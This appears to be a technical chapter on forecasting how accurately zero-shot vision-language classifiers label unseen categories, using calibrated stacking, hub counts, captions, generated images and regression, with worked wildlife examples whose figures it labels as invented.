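A hub may have high accuracy itself, since it attracts its own inputs as well as those of other categories. The categories that lose inputs to it have low accuracy. A prototype that attracts almost no inputs in this test is therefore as much of a warning as one that attracts 420, unless it is unlike all the labelled animals.

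### The pull towards seen categories

So far the classifier has chosen only among the names of unseen categories. In the generalised setting, inputs come from both seen and unseen categories, and the classifier chooses among the names of both. Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016) measured how this longer list affects accuracy on each kind of category in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*. Accuracies are in percent, and "synthesised" is the better of two versions of Changpinyo and colleagues' method of mixing base classifiers.

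| Method and images | Unseen, unseen names only | Unseen, all names | Seen, seen names only | Seen, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribute prediction, animals | 51.1 | 2.4 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| Synthesised, animals | 73.4 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Direct attribute prediction, birds | 38.8 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Synthesised, birds | 54.4 | 13.2 | 73.0 | 72.0 |

The 0.4% accuracy on unseen animals is worse than guessing among the 50 names, which would give 2%. Seen categories lost almost no accuracy when more names were added, so the list's length can't explain this. Chao and colleagues attribute it to training, in which the classifiers for seen categories never had unseen animals as counterexamples and so didn't learn to give them low scores.

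An ordinary average hides the failure. For the synthesised animal classifier, the mean of 81.0 and 0.4 is a respectable-looking 40.7. Xian and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean of seen accuracy *S* and unseen accuracy *U*,

$$H=\frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

which is 0.8 here.

### Subtracting a constant from the seen scores

Chao and colleagues also propose a simple repair, calibrated stacking. It subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen category before choosing the highest:

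$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_c\left(f_c(x)-\gamma\,[c\text{ is seen}]\right)$$

The bracket is 1 for a seen category and 0 for an unseen one. If an okapi photograph scores 0.70 for "horse" and 0.62 for "okapi", any γ above 0.08 corrects the prediction to "okapi". Setting γ = 0 leaves the scores unchanged, and a very large γ rules out the seen categories.

Varying γ traces a curve of seen accuracy against unseen accuracy, and the area under it summarises how well a classifier can balance the two. On the animals, the synthesised classifier had an area of 0.583 with calibrated stacking and at most 0.424 with two methods that first decide whether an image is novel. *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* prefers the area for comparing methods, because a harmonic mean reflects only one degree of bias towards seen categories. A user who wants a forecast still needs the accuracy at the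 single γ the classifier will run with.

Held-out categories supply an estimate. Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, hide some categories completely and set aside a fifth of the images from the remaining training categories. They train on the rest, test both groups against the full list, and keep the γ with the highest harmonic mean. Invented results might look like this:

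| γ | Held-out categories | Seen categories | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 80% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 74% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 62% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 35% | 43% |

They then retrain with the hidden categories included and apply the chosen γ (0.2 in this example) to the truly unseen ones. Averaged over eight methods, the harmonic mean rose from 28.5 to 42.2 on birds and from 28.2 to 57.1 on animals. Part of the gain came from retuning the regularisation, the penalty on large weights, in the same way. The chosen γ evidently transferred well enough to be useful, though it may not have been the best value for the unseen categories.

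The γ that works best for the held-out categories may not be the best for the unseen ones. Retraining can change the scale of the scores, and returning the held-out categories to training adds seen names, each of which gives another chance for a high seen score. The unseen categories may also be more or less like the seen ones than the held-out categories were. In the table, an error of 0.1 in γ changes the accuracy from 48% to either 30% or 56%, so a forecast should also give the accuracies at neighbouring values. Repeating the procedure with different held-out groups shows how much the best γ varies.

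The right γ also depends on how common the unseen categories will be. Chao and colleagues suggest interpreting γ as a prior belief that an input is from an unseen category. The harmonic mean gives seen and unseen categories equal weight, however common each group is. If only 2% of the wildlife project's photographs show unseen animals, setting γ to 0.2 lowers overall accuracy from 78.5% to 61.7%. That loss may be acceptable if a team is searching for okapis rather than counting zebras.

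A single constant also treats all unseen categories alike. It may correct the predictions for walruses while okapis are still classified as "zebra", so the user should record which seen category was wrongly predicted for each held-out input, as well as the average result.

### Do vision-language models have the same problems?

A CLIP-type model does not regress images onto category vectors, so Shigeto and colleagues' explanation does not apply directly. It still looks for the nearest prototype in a space of several hundred dimensions, and hubs can arise there for other reasons. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied one of them on ten image datasets. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, and some methods shift the two groups together in the hope of better accuracy. With *g* for the average image vector minus the average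 text vector, a shift along *g* favours category *c* in proportion to

$$b_c=-\,g\cdot t_c$$

where $t_c$ is the category's prototype. No labels go into this number. After a strong shift, its rank correlation with the number of images each category received was 0.74 on average, and between 0.57 and 0.89 on the individual datasets. At the worst setting for each dataset, five categories absorbed on average 67% of the images that had been right before and were now wrong.

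This is good evidence that a user can identify hubs in CLIP from a label-free number, but only when the model has been deliberately over-corrected. For the model as downloaded, the user has to count how many predictions each category receives. When Sato and colleagues varied the shift, accuracy fell as the Gini coefficient of these counts rose on all ten datasets. The same pattern held on nine of ten datasets across checkpoints of a retrained CLIP. They warn that unequal category sizes also raise the coefficient. In the seen-input test, a user can partly avoid this problem by taking the same number of images from every seen category.

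The bias towards familiar categories takes a different form in these models. CLIP as downloaded scores "monarch" the same way whether or not the user has labelled monarchs, so there is no group of seen categories whose scores could be lowered by a constant. But Tian, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Neutral-Reference Prompting for Vision-Language Models*, describe pairs in which the model often mistakes category B for A but rarely A for B, and attribute this to imbalance in the pretraining data. To find which category the model favours, they compare each prototype with two neutral inputs, a prompt such as "a photo of an object" and the pixel-by-pixel average of the training images. If "monarch" scores clearly higher than "viceroy" on both, the model will probably label unclear photographs of either butterfly as monarchs.

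Tian and colleagues use these scores to reverse doubtful predictions, and report higher accuracy on unseen categories across 15 benchmarks. They also argue that tuning a model on labelled categories removes the bias for those categories but not for others. If so, a tuned model's errors on its tuning categories would understate the problem, and users would get a better estimate from categories left out of tuning. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (2025) reports that tuning with CoOp, which learns the words around category names from a few labelled images, also rapidly reduces accuracy on new categories. That alone doesn't show that the model assigns the misclassified images to the tuned categories.

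For general models, the evidence is less direct. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar subjects, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked models to count. Average accuracy was 17%, and removing the backgrounds raised it by 21 points, so familiar surroundings seem to trigger the familiar answer. A model that reports three stripes when there are four might also call an okapi a zebra, though counting stripes is a different task from naming a new species. Users can still run the hub test on general models, which have no prototypes to compare, because the test needs only their answers. The user shows the model photographs of seen categories, offers only the unseen names as options, shuffles their order, and counts how often the model chooses each name.

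## Testing on captions and generated images in place of real ones

The hub test uses real photographs of other animals, but a user can also test the classifier on artificial examples of the category in question. A language model can write fifty captions for imagined okapi photographs, and an image generator can make the pictures. Each example is labelled "okapi" because that is what the user requested, so the user can count errors as in an ordinary test. The count predicts real errors only if the artificial examples resemble the photographs that the classifier will get.

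### Why a caption can stand in for a photograph

A CLIP-type model places images and text in the same vector space, so it can classify a caption the same way it classifies a photograph. If the vector for "an okapi drinking at a forest stream" is closer to the "zebra" prototype than to the "okapi" one, the vector for a photograph of that scene may be too.

However, because image and text vectors occupy separate regions, there is an offset between a photograph's vector and its caption's, known as the modality gap. Let *t* be the caption's vector, *g* the gap and *x* = *t* + *g* the photograph's vector. The photograph's preference for category *a* over category *b*, whose prototypes are $p_a$ and $p_b$, is then

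$$x\cdot(p_a-p_b)=t\cdot(p_a-p_b)+g\cdot(p_a-p_b)$$

If the last term is zero, the caption and the photograph get the same label. Zohar and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the gap is roughly the same for all matching pairs and runs parallel to the boundaries between categories, which would make that term about zero.

Real gaps fit this description only loosely. In *Bridge the Modality and Capability Gaps in Vision-Language Model Selection*, Yi, He and colleagues (2024) compared the gaps of individual ImageNet pairs with the average gap. The mean cosine was 0.68 (about 47 degrees), and within a single category it was 0.85 (about 32 degrees). The last term can therefore change the predicted label. If a viceroy caption favours "viceroy" by 0.02 but the gap favours "monarch" by 0.03, the model labels the caption correctly and the photograph wrongly.

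### Forecasting accuracy from captions

Zohar and colleagues introduced this kind of forecast with LOVM, their benchmark of 35 models and 23 datasets. They had GPT-3.5 write 50 captions per category, prompting it for "long and confusing image captions". They also had it list synonyms for each category name, such as "seat" for "chair".

They computed two groups of scores from these texts for every model and dataset. Classification scores measure how many captions the model labels correctly when the captions are used in place of images. Separation scores measure how tightly the captions of one category cluster and how far they lie from those of other categories. They also include the cosine similarity between each category name and its synonyms, on the theory that a model that represents chairs well will place "chair" near "seat".

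Zohar and colleagues then used a linear model to forecast accuracy from the scores. To forecast one model's accuracy on one dataset, they fitted the linear model without any results for that model or that dataset. To rank models on a dataset, they left out only that dataset's results. The baseline forecast for every other task was each model's ImageNet accuracy.

| Scores used | Mean absolute error | Share of the best five models found | Rank correlation among the top five |
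|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.228 | 0.504 | 0.186 |
| Caption classification | 0.182 | 0.252 | 0.058 |
| Caption separation | 0.145 | 0.270 | -0.014 |
| ImageNet accuracy and separation | 0.145 | 0.539 | 0.197 |

The rank correlation here is Kendall's, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

Separation scores forecast accuracy much better than the ImageNet baseline did, but alone they ranked models much worse. This can happen because some datasets are hard for every model. If the captions for retina scans overlap in all 35 models, the forecast is correctly low for all of them, but it doesn't help to choose between them.

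The comparison of errors also gives the captions an advantage. The linear model could learn from other datasets how high accuracy usually is, while the baseline applied ImageNet accuracy unchanged to tasks as different as retina scans and distance estimation. Some of the drop in error from 0.228 to 0.145 probably comes from this fitting. The captions contributed something, since Zohar and colleagues report that the caption-based forecasts accounted for 55% of the variation in accuracy. But an average error of 14.5 percentage points is large for someone deciding whether a classifier is good enough to use.

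The result also depends on which language model writes the captions. *Learning to Rank Pre-trained Vision-Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2024) criticises LOVM because its predictions are sensitive to the quality of the language model's text.

### Correcting the captions for the gap

Yi and colleagues tested captions directly on ImageNet, with 43 models and 50 captions per category. The accuracy that each model achieved on the captions was a poor match for its accuracy on the images. Their method, SWAB, therefore moves each caption vector to where an image vector would probably be:

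1. For each category with labelled images, subtract the prototype from the average image vector. This gives the category's own gap.
2. Use a separate text encoder to measure how similar each labelled category's name is to each new category's name.
3. Estimate the new category's gap as a weighted average of the known gaps, with more weight on similar names.
4. Add the estimated gap to the caption vectors and compute the scores from the results.

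In symbols, with $g_i$ for the gap of labelled category *i* and $w_{ij}$ for its weight in the estimate for new category *j*,

$$\hat g_j=\sum_i w_{ij}\,g_i,\qquad \tilde t=t+\hat g_j$$

The weights come from optimal transport, which matches two sets so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the mismatch between two categories is smaller when their names are more similar, and every labelled category must contribute the same total weight. This prevents SWAB from using zebras for every hoofed animal, but it can also force some weight onto poor matches.

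SWAB also makes a second ranking from each model's rank on similar labelled categories, and averages the two rankings. Yi and colleagues added the second ranking because rankings vary so much between datasets. The average difference between a model's best and worst rank was 39 places out of 43.

When the ranking used only scores computed from captions, correcting the gap raised the share of the best five models it identified from 0.216 to 0.371, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.061 to 0.080. The full method identified a share of 0.504, compared with 0.446 for LOVM's method and 0.443 for ImageNet accuracy.

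### What the caption methods gain in accuracy

A user normally deploys only one model, so finding half of the best five may not be much use. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures regret, the accuracy lost by using the selected model instead of the best one available. If a method selects a model with 73% accuracy when the best has 80%, the regret is 7 points.

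They also found two leaks in the earlier tests. LOVM's method and SWAB both used the true rankings on the test dataset to help choose their scores, and both took ImageNet accuracy as an input although ImageNet was one of the test datasets. Removing the leaks lowered SWAB's share of the best five from 0.504 to 0.474 and its rank correlation from 0.320 to 0.283. The table gives the average regret on the 22 remaining datasets.

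| How the user selects the model | Regret, in points |
|---|---|
| Highest ImageNet accuracy | 7.23 |
| LOVM's method | 7.11 |
| SWAB | 7.39 |
| Highest average accuracy on the other datasets | 5.83 |
| Same, with more weight on similar datasets | 4.66 |

On this measure, the two caption methods did almost no better than looking up ImageNet accuracy, and worse than averaging accuracy over other labelled datasets. This was still true after Kwon and colleagues retuned both methods to reduce regret.

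Their own method, in the last row, uses text only to judge which labelled datasets resemble the new task, based on image type, category names and how finely the names divide the subject. Randomly shuffling its weights among the datasets raised regret to 9.08 points, so it matters which datasets get the weight. For someone choosing a model, text therefore seems more useful for finding relevant tests on real images than for replacing the images.

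All these results are for averages over whole datasets, so they do not show whether captions or generated images can be used to identify the categories that a given model gets wrong.

### Drawing the missing photographs

Robbins and colleagues make that kind of forecast with generated images. GPT-4o writes varied, realistic captions for each category, and an image generator, SDXL-Lightning, then turns them into 20 pictures. The captions make the pictures more varied. When Robbins and colleagues repeated the prompt "a photo of a woman", the generator drew almost the same picture each time.

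The user can then have the model classify the pictures and count the errors. With only 20 pictures and a true accuracy of 70%, the accuracy estimated this way is typically off by about ten percentage points. The count also treats a correct answer the same whether the model chose it by a narrow margin or a wide one. Robbins and colleagues therefore propose two scores that account for how close each decision was.

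The consistency score compares directions. Let $I_{ik}$ be the vector of the *k*th generated picture of category *i*, $\bar I_j$ the average picture of a rival category *j*, and $T_i$ and $T_j$ the text vectors of the two names. The score for the picture is

$$s_k=\min_{j\ne i}\ \cos\left(I_{ik}-\bar I_j,\ T_i-T_j\right)$$

The score is 1 if the direction from the rival's pictures to this one matches the direction from the rival's name to the right name. Both picture vectors include the modality gap, so subtracting one from the other removes whatever part of the gap they share. Taking the minimum over the rivals selects the one most likely to cause confusion.

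The multimodal silhouette compares distances. It measures how far the picture is from its own category, *a*, and from the closest rival, *b*, counting distances both to pictures and to names:

$$a=1-\cos(I_{ik},\bar I_i)+\lambda\left[1-\cos(I_{ik},T_i)\right]$$

$$b=\min_{j\ne i}\left\{1-\cos(I_{ik},\bar I_j)+\lambda\left[1-\cos(I_{ik},T_j)\right]\right\}$$

$$\mathrm{sil}=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

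With λ = 2.5, the distance to the name counts two and a half times as much as the distance to the pictures. The silhouette is positive when the picture is closer to its own category.

A category's consistency score and silhouette are each averages over its pictures. The compound score is the consistency score plus four times the silhouette, and the factor of four puts the two on about the same scale.

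### One score by hand

Suppose the only categories are okapi and zebra, and vectors have three coordinates. The text vectors are (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "okapi" and (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "zebra". Two generated okapi images have vectors (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) and (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), and the average vector for the zebra images is (0.48, 0.36, 0.80). The third coordinate represents the modality gap, since it is positive in the image vectors and zero in the text vectors.

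The consistency score uses the difference between the names, which is (-0.2, 0.2, 0). Subtracting the average zebra picture from the first okapi gives (-0.12, 0.12, 0), which points in the same direction, so the score is 1. For the second okapi, the difference is (0, 0.24, -0.16) and the cosine is 0.59.

| | First okapi | Second okapi |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with "okapi" | 0.600 | 0.768 |
| Cosine with "zebra" | 0.576 | 0.744 |
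| Cosine with average okapi picture | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Cosine with average zebra picture | 0.986 | 0.958 |
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| *a* | 1.007 | 0.587 |
| *b* | 1.074 | 0.682 |
| Silhouette | 0.063 | 0.139 |

For the first okapi, *a* is (1 - 0.993) + 2.5 × (1 - 0.600) = 1.007 and *b* is (1 - 0.986) + 2.5 × (1 - 0.576) = 1.074. The silhouette is their difference, 0.067, divided by 1.074. Over both pictures, consistency averages 0.79 and the silhouette 0.10, so the compound score for okapi is 0.79 + 4 × 0.10 = 1.20.

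The table shows the modality gap. The first okapi picture has a cosine similarity of 0.986 with the average zebra picture but only 0.600 with the word "okapi". A fixed threshold on picture-name similarity would therefore be of little use, so both scores compare categories instead.

The model labels both pictures correctly, so simple counting gives 100%. If the second vector were (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), the model would label that picture a zebra, the count would fall to 50%, and the compound score would fall to 0.49. The compound score can rank categories but is not a percentage.

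### How well the scores matched real accuracy

The table gives the rank correlations between these scores and CLIP's per-category accuracy on real images, for the ten datasets that Robbins and colleagues used. "Counting" is the share of pictures or captions that the model labelled correctly. The caption scores use written descriptions instead of pictures.

| Dataset | CLIP's real accuracy | Pictures, compound score | Pictures, counting | Captions, compound score | Captions, counting |
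|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 52% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Cars | 58% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Aircraft | 17% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Food | 82% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet | 62% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| ObjectNet | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64% | 0.60 | 0.56 | -0.10 | -0.04 |
| Flowers | 65% | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
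| Pets | 80% | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Satellite images | 51% | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Generated pictures worked better than captions. Their compound scores had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for captions, and captions did better only on food. One likely reason is that every caption contained the exact category name. A text encoder can match "a photo of a grevillea with red flowers" to "grevillea" even if the model hasn't learned what a grevillea looks like, whereas a picture tests whether the model has linked the name to an appearance.

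The advantage of the compound score over counting is much less certain. Robbins and colleagues write that the score had a higher correlation on a significant majority of datasets, but in their figures it is ahead on four, behind on five and level on one. Without the birds, both methods average a correlation of 0.50. The gain on birds is large, from 0.57 with counting to 0.77 with the score over 200 species, so the score may be worth computing for long lists of very similar categories. Elsewhere, counting seems to do as well and is easier to explain.

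A correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 is stronger than any found for distance in a hierarchy, where the best count had a correlation of -0.22. The tests differ too much to compare exactly, but generated pictures are among the more promising signals for single categories.

The correlation also depends on the model. Robbins and colleagues repeated the test with SigLIP and FLAVA, which also embed both images and text. On flowers, the compound score's correlation was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.62 for FLAVA but only 0.27 for SigLIP. On satellite images, it was 0.55 for CLIP, 0.51 for FLAVA and 0.25 for SigLIP. A user who finds that the score works for one model should therefore test it again on seen categories before relying on it for another.

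The forecast changes with the list of rival categories, as it should. Robbins and colleagues built a website that makes such forecasts for any category a user types in. It predicted that CLIP would recognise the spotted lanternfly, an invasive insect, 63% of the time when the rivals were similar-looking insects and 78% of the time when they were endangered insects from the same region. They did not check these forecasts against photographs of the insects.

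### Where generated pictures mislead

Sometimes the generator draws the wrong thing because a category's name has more than one meaning. The aircraft dataset includes a military jet called the Tornado, but SDXL-Lightning drew a storm. CLIP's low score on these images wrongly predicted failure, since it recognised real photographs of the jet very well. *Can Synthetic Images Serve as Effective and Efficient Class Prototypes?* (2025) reports the same problem with "boxer", for which the generator may draw a human boxer instead of a dog. These mistakes are easy to catch by looking at the pictures, and a prompt such as "a tornado, a type of aircraft" may fix them.

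A misleading score is harder to detect from the generated pictures alone when they are correct but too typical. The generated apple pies were all clearly apple pies, and no other category in the food dataset was a pie, so the category scored very well. But CLIP did badly on the real photographs, which often showed small pastries, deconstructed desserts or mostly the things around the pie.

ObjectNet has this problem throughout. Its photographs show objects in deliberately odd positions and cluttered scenes, such as a small rocking chair lying on its side on a bed. The generator drew ordinary rocking chairs, and the correlation was 0.25. The generated pictures test how well the model recognises a rocking chair in a normal pose, which is evidently a poor predictor of how well it recognises one on its side.

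The wildlife project could run into the same trouble. If the generator draws okapis from the side in good light, the test covers only the easier of the two worlds described earlier. The project can also request night-time infrared pictures in which leaves hide most of the animal, and compare the two scores. A large drop would mean that the forecast depends heavily on the conditions in which the cameras photograph okapis. Robbins and colleagues leave the option for users to describe such conditions to future work, so it is not known how much this would improve the forecasts.

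A low correlation can have causes other than poor generated images. CLIP labels 82% of the food photographs and 80% of the pets correctly, so the unstable order of easy categories may explain part of the low correlations there. This instability can't be the only cause, because SigLIP's correlations were 0.60 on cars and 0.56 on pets even though its accuracy was higher still (93% and 92%).

### When the generator and the classifier share a mistake

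The generator turns a category's name into a picture, and the classifier turns the picture back into a name. If only one of them associates the name with the wrong kind of picture, the classifier returns the wrong name and the score is low, as with the Tornado. If both make the same mistake, the classifier can still return the right name.

Suppose many web pages caption photographs of monarch butterflies as "viceroy". A generator trained on those pages may draw a monarch when the user asks for a viceroy, and a classifier trained on the same pages may label that image a viceroy. The category then scores well, although the classifier may mislabel real viceroys. An error made by the generator alone tends to lower the predicted accuracy. A shared error is worse for a user looking for failures because it tends to raise the prediction.

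Some overlap of this kind is likely. Robbins and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion, the family of generators that includes SDXL, as CLIP-based because it uses a text encoder from a CLIP-type model. They also report that SDXL-Lightning was trained on LAION-5B, a very large set of captioned web images. The CLIP model in their main test had a different text encoder and different training data, but that data also came from the web and may contain many of the same mistakes.

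They did not test for shared errors, and their results do not settle whether such errors affected the scores. If shared errors hid many of CLIP's mistakes in particular, the scores should predict CLIP's accuracy less well than that of other models. The average correlation was 0.53 for CLIP, 0.45 for SigLIP and 0.57 for FLAVA, which shows no such pattern. But all three models learned from paired images and text, so they may share mistakes with the generator to a similar degree. Rank correlation would also not detect any inflation that raised all the scores without changing their order.

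The best protection is to compare the pictures with a source outside both models, such as a field guide, to check, for example, that the generated viceroys have the black line across the hindwing. Using several generators may also help. *GenSyn10* (2026), a synthetic version of a small image dataset, uses three generators with different architectures. If the classifier does well on one generator's pictures of a category and badly on another's, at least one set is probably misleading. Similar results across generators are weaker evidence that the pictures are accurate, because all the generators may have learned from the same captions.

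### Do better generators make better tests?

More realistic pictures do not always give better forecasts. Robbins and colleagues repeated their test on four datasets with DALL-E 3, whose pictures they found more compelling than SDXL's. Averaged over the three models, the correlation was 0.63 with DALL-E 3 and 0.59 with SDXL. DALL-E 3 did better on small photographs and satellite images but worse on birds for all three models.

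Newer image generators could be misleading. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 ImageNet categories. Pictures from newer generators were easier for classifiers trained on real photographs to label, but classifiers trained only on those pictures did worse on real photographs.

Both trends are consistent with a loss of variety. When the prompt was just a category name, many of the generators that made poor training data produced pictures that looked realistic individually but together covered only a small part of the variety in real photographs. A test on such pictures would have the same weakness as the apple pies and overestimate the classifier's accuracy.

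Detailed prompts reduced the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues got theirs by having a language model describe real photographs from each category, which a user with no okapi photographs can't do. The invented captions that Robbins and colleagues used are the nearest substitute, but they may not cover the same range as real scenes. Even detailed prompts did little to correct fine texture, which could matter for species that differ mainly in the pattern of their feathers or scales.

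A user who has a few unlabelled photographs can compare the generated pictures with them. *SynQuE* (2025) tests ways to judge synthetic datasets by this kind of comparison, mostly with 30 real samples. Overall, these methods were moderate to strong predictors of a dataset's usefulness, and more real samples helped, but the results for image classification were inconsistent.

Rendering offers more control than generation. In *RealityBench*, Perrault, Takiar and colleagues (2026) built scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair in the 3D program Blender. Because the contents of each scene are specified in the program, the labels are correct even when the picture is poor. They also imitated real phone cameras by misplacing the focus in 15% of frames and adding hand shake to another 15%. Rendering could produce as many pictures of a rocking chair on its side as a user wants. However, it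 requires a 3D model of each category, and there may not be one for a rare species.

### General multimodal models

The consistency score and the silhouette need access to a model's image and text vectors. If a general model only returns answers, a user can still show it the generated pictures with the list of category names and count its errors. Little may be lost this way, since counting errors did about as well as the compound score on most of the ten datasets.

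Recent tests suggest that synthetic images can help compare such models. Perrault and colleagues ranked 22 models on three questions, once using rendered scenes and once using real photographs. The rank correlation was at least 0.63 for each question. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), models scored lower on 50 synthetic street scenes than on 50 photographs, but their ranking was the same.

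Average accuracy on generated images can also be close to that on real ones. In *BLEnD-Vis*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked models which part of the world a food, sport or custom came from. The models' accuracy on pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image differed by only 1.7% from their accuracy on real photographs that people had selected.

A model's average accuracy on generated pictures can match its average on real ones even if its accuracy on individual categories differs. If a model did 20 points better on generated pictures of Greek dishes than on real ones, and 20 points worse for Ethiopian dishes, the two averages would be the same. A user who wants to know which categories a general model will get wrong therefore needs to generate pictures for a few dozen seen categories and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the real photographs, category by category.

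## Combining the signals and checking the forecast against the first data

The wildlife project can now have half a dozen numbers for each unseen animal, such as a caption count, a hub count and the share of generated pictures that the classifier labels correctly. They are on different scales and sometimes disagree. The project can compute the same numbers for labelled animals, whose real accuracy it can measure, and use those animals to decide how much weight each signal deserves:

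1. Hold out some labelled categories, as in the rehearsal, and record the classifier's accuracy on each.
2. Compute every signal for each held-out category in the same way as for the unseen ones.
3. Fit a small model that predicts accuracy from one or two of the signals.
4. Leave one category out of the fit, forecast its accuracy from the others, and repeat this for every category. If labelled data come from several datasets, leave out a whole dataset at a time.
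5. Compare the average error with that of a forecast that ignores the signals and always gives the mean accuracy of the other categories.

If the signals do not beat the mean in step 5, the project should report the mean with its wide range.

For step 3, Robbins and colleagues use beta regression. It describes a category's accuracy by a beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The signals determine both:

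$$\log\alpha=X\cdot\theta_1,\qquad \log\beta=X\cdot\theta_2,\qquad \text{mean accuracy}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

*X* is the list of signals for the category, and fitting the model sets the weights θ₁ and θ₂. If α is 6 and β is 2, the forecast is 75% with a standard deviation of 14 points. If they are 60 and 20, the forecast is still 75%, but the standard deviation is 5 points. The model therefore estimates the uncertainty of its forecast as well as the accuracy. Robbins and colleagues report no error for the percentages they get this way, so a user has to measure it in step 4.

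### Six held-out animals and three unseen ones

The next table has invented figures for six held-out animals. The signal is the share of 20 generated pictures that the classifier labels correctly. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model is a straight line instead of a beta regression. The last two columns are forecasts made without the animal in question.

| Held-out animal | Pictures labelled correctly | Captions found | Real accuracy | Forecast from pictures | Forecast from mean |
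|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 95% | 100,000 | 90% | 83% | 60% |
| Tiger | 90% | 1,000,000 | 75% | 84% | 63% |
| Horse | 80% | 1,000,000 | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| Bear | 70% | 1,000,000 | 45% | 63% | 69% |
| Seal | 60% | 100,000 | 60% | 43% | 66% |
| Bison | 55% | 100,000 | 40% | 47% | 70% |

The forecasts from pictures are off by 11.5 points on average and the forecasts from the mean by 20, so the signal is worth using. Fitted to all six animals, the line is

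$$\text{accuracy}=65+1.08\times(\text{pictures labelled correctly}-75)$$

in percent. The project applies it to the three unseen animals and lists them with the riskiest at the top:

| Unseen animal | Pictures labelled correctly | Forecast | 95% range | Most common wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapir | 25% | none | none | wild boar (11 of 20) |
| Okapi | 60% | 49% | 13% to 84% | zebra (6 of 20) |
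| Walrus | 85% | 76% | 41% to 100% | seal (3 of 20) |

The last column lists the pairs to watch. Okapi and zebra also had the highest bound in the class-attribute matrix, so two quite different signals point to that pair.

The ranges are wide, but without the signal every animal's range would be 9% to 100%. They also allow for uncertainty in the line's position due to the small number of animals. The order of the animals is more certain than the percentages. If the line's assumptions hold, the probability that the classifier is more accurate on walruses than on okapis is about 90%, even though their ranges overlap from 41% to 84%.

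Real forecasts will usually be worse than this. The rank correlation in the invented table is 0.89, but the highest Robbins and colleagues found with any of their image scores was 0.81, and many were below 0.5.

### Too many signals for too few categories

Adding the logarithm of the caption count in the table as a second signal makes the forecast worse for left-out animals. The error on them rises from 11.5 to 15.2 points, although the average error on the six animals used to fit the model falls from 8.1 to 7.2 points. The fitted model also predicts that accuracy falls by 8 points when there are ten times as many captions, the opposite of what studies of thousands of concepts found. This result comes largely from one animal, the bear, which has many captions and a low accuracy.

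With five signals, the model would have six numbers to adjust and could fit six animals perfectly, even if the signals were random. Trying many signals one at a time and keeping the best is only a little safer. With six animals, a worthless signal has a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.81 or below -0.81. With ten independent worthless signals, the chance that at least one has a correlation that strong is 40%. The project should therefore choose its signal before looking at the accuracies, or repeat the choice inside step 4 every time it leaves an animal out.

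Elsahar and Gallé (2019), in *To Annotate or Not?*, found little benefit from combining signals even with more data. They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews from one of 23 domains, such as a type of product, and forecast how much accuracy would drop on another. Always predicting the mean drop gave an average error of 5.2 points, compared with 2.15 for the best of six signals and 2.22 for a regression on all six. They suggest there may have been too few data points to fit the six-signal regression.

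They also forecast the drop for part-of-speech taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on. For these taggers, the mean was off by only 1.06 points, and three of the six signals did worse. A signal is of little use when accuracy hardly varies, and only the comparison with the mean shows this.

### Signals outside the fitted range

The line would forecast 11% accuracy for the tapir, but the project should not report that number. Only 25% of the tapir's pictures were labelled correctly, compared with 55% to 95% for the held-out animals, and the table doesn't show whether the line still holds at 25%. For an animal with 10% of its pictures labelled correctly, the line would forecast an accuracy of -5%. Beta regression would keep the forecast between 0% and 100%, but it would still extrapolate beyond the data.

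A value far outside the range often has a different cause from the values inside it. A low share for the held-out animals may mean that the classifier confuses similar species, but the tapir's share may be low because the generator produced pictures of wild boars and the classifier labelled them correctly. The Tornado jet got its misleadingly low score this way. The project should therefore check the tapir pictures and, if they are wrong, replace them and compute the signal again. If the pictures are right, the project can either keep the tapir at the top of the list without a percentage or hold out some harder animals to extend the range.

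A category can be within the range of both signals and still be unlike any held-out category. If every held-out animal with few captions also had a low picture score, the table would not show what to expect from an animal with few captions and a high score. Plotting one signal against the other and marking the unseen categories is usually enough to find such cases.

### What the first unlabelled photographs add

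Once the cameras are running, the project can compare the classifier's labels with what the rangers know. Suppose the classifier labels 30% of the photographs "okapi", and the rangers are sure that okapis appear in at most 2% of them. Then at most one in fifteen "okapi" labels can be right. The project can do this check without labelled photographs if it has a reliable estimate of how often the animal appears in the photographs.

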